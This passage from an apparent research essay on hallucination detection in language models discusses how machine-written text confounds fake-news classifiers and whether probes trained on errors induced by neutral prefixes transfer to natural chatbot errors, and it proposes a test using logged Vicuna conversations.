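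However, a language model had written every false article in the training data, and people had written every true one, so a classifier could have done well by recognising machine-written prose. Aristombayeva and colleagues tested this in Russian by having a model rewrite the truthful articles without changing any facts. The table shows the share of each kind of text that each of the two classifiers flagged as false.

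| Text | ReMBERT | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people, true | 35.2% | 22.1% |
| Written by people, false | 100% | 96.2% |
| Written by a model, true | 100% | 58.6% |
| Written by a model, false | 98.6% | 89.3% |

ReMBERT separated true articles from false ones well in human writing, but it could not do so in machine writing, where it flagged every true article that a model had rewritten. mDeBERTa could still partly tell them apart, but it flagged more than half of the accurate rewrites.

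Only the bottom two rows matter for hallucination detection, because a tool that checks a chatbot reads only text written by a model. ReMBERT would be useless for that job, despite its excellent transfer to real false news. Its success on human writing may also not depend purely on truth, because the false stories and the truthful articles came from different kinds of source. Aristombayeva and colleagues acknowledge that differences in source and register may have helped the classifiers.

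Neutral-prefix experiments avoid this confound because the same model writes both the right and the wrong answers, in the same format and usually in a few words. A probe therefore can't succeed by distinguishing human-written text from model-written text. It might still rely on other shortcuts, such as low certainty or the topics a model tends to get wrong.

### How far this reaches neutral prefixes

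Most of this evidence concerns synthetic errors: edited summaries, altered sources, inserted claims and rewritten news. It probably overstates how much performance a detector would lose in moving from hallucinations induced by neutral prefixes to natural ones. In the synthetic sets, someone chose the error and the text often came from a different writer, so a detector could learn the editor's habits. When Llama answers "Arctic fox", the error comes from the model itself, and its activations come from a real attempt to answer. The translation study, which is the closest parallel, found that most methods performed about as well on disturbed translations as on natural ones once the two sets were matched.

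There are also reasons to expect a probe trained on HK+ errors to do less well on natural ones. HK+ errors all concern facts the model seems to know, whereas natural errors include many on facts it never learned (HK−), as well as faulty sums and misread documents. The probe may still detect some HK− errors, since a classifier in the earlier work had trouble distinguishing them from HK+ errors by their activations. There is much less reason to expect it to detect errors of reasoning.

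Hallucination detectors can perform worse after a change of task than after a change in the source of the hallucinations. CH-Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on two of their tasks generalised poorly to the third. They could not tell whether the probes had learned peculiarities of each dataset or whether hallucinations have no common signal. Lin and colleagues' trained detectors performed almost as well on reviews from a different conference, or when a different language model had inserted the errors. But four existing verification tools, built for other kinds of text, performed at about the level of chance on whole reviews.

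This complicates comparisons between trivia questions and real chats. If a probe trained on induced errors in five-token trivia answers failed on long replies about tax or medicine, the failure would not show that neutral prefixes produce unrepresentative errors, because a probe trained on natural trivia errors might fail in the same way.

All of these experiments test detectors. They do not estimate how a hallucination rate measured after a neutral prefix relates to the rate in ordinary use, or test whether steering vectors from induced errors would repair natural ones. They offer only hints about mechanisms. For example, ALTI did a little worse on natural translations than on disturbed ones, as one would expect if only some natural hallucinations come from the model making too little use of the source.

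### A direct test

Simhi and colleagues suggest that future work should test whether the findings hold for real user prompts and the models' answers to them. For detectors, the experimental design that CH-Wang and colleagues used would suit this well. Researchers would train one probe on errors that follow neutral prefixes and another on errors from chat logs, then test each on held-out errors of both kinds. If the two probes do equally well on the logged errors, induced errors are good enough as training data. If the prefix-trained probe does much worse on them, something about the inducement is probably the cause, provided that both sets contain short factual questions and the same model answered them.

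Nearly half of the conversations in AuthenHallu come from Vicuna-13B, whose weights are public, so researchers could run the logged exchanges through the model again and read its activations. If Vicuna made a proportional share of the dataset's 157 factual errors, it made about 75. If a probe caught 70% of those, the margin of error would be roughly ten percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large failure of transfer but not a small one. Some of the 75 would also be needed to train the second probe, and many come from long replies, so a proper test would need a larger log.

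Researchers could use the same log to test fixes. They could give Vicuna the usual knowledge test on each logged question, then apply a steering vector computed from the model's neutral-prefix errors and count how many natural errors the vector corrects and how many correct answers it makes wrong. They should also try a random vector of the same size, a control that *HACK* lacks.
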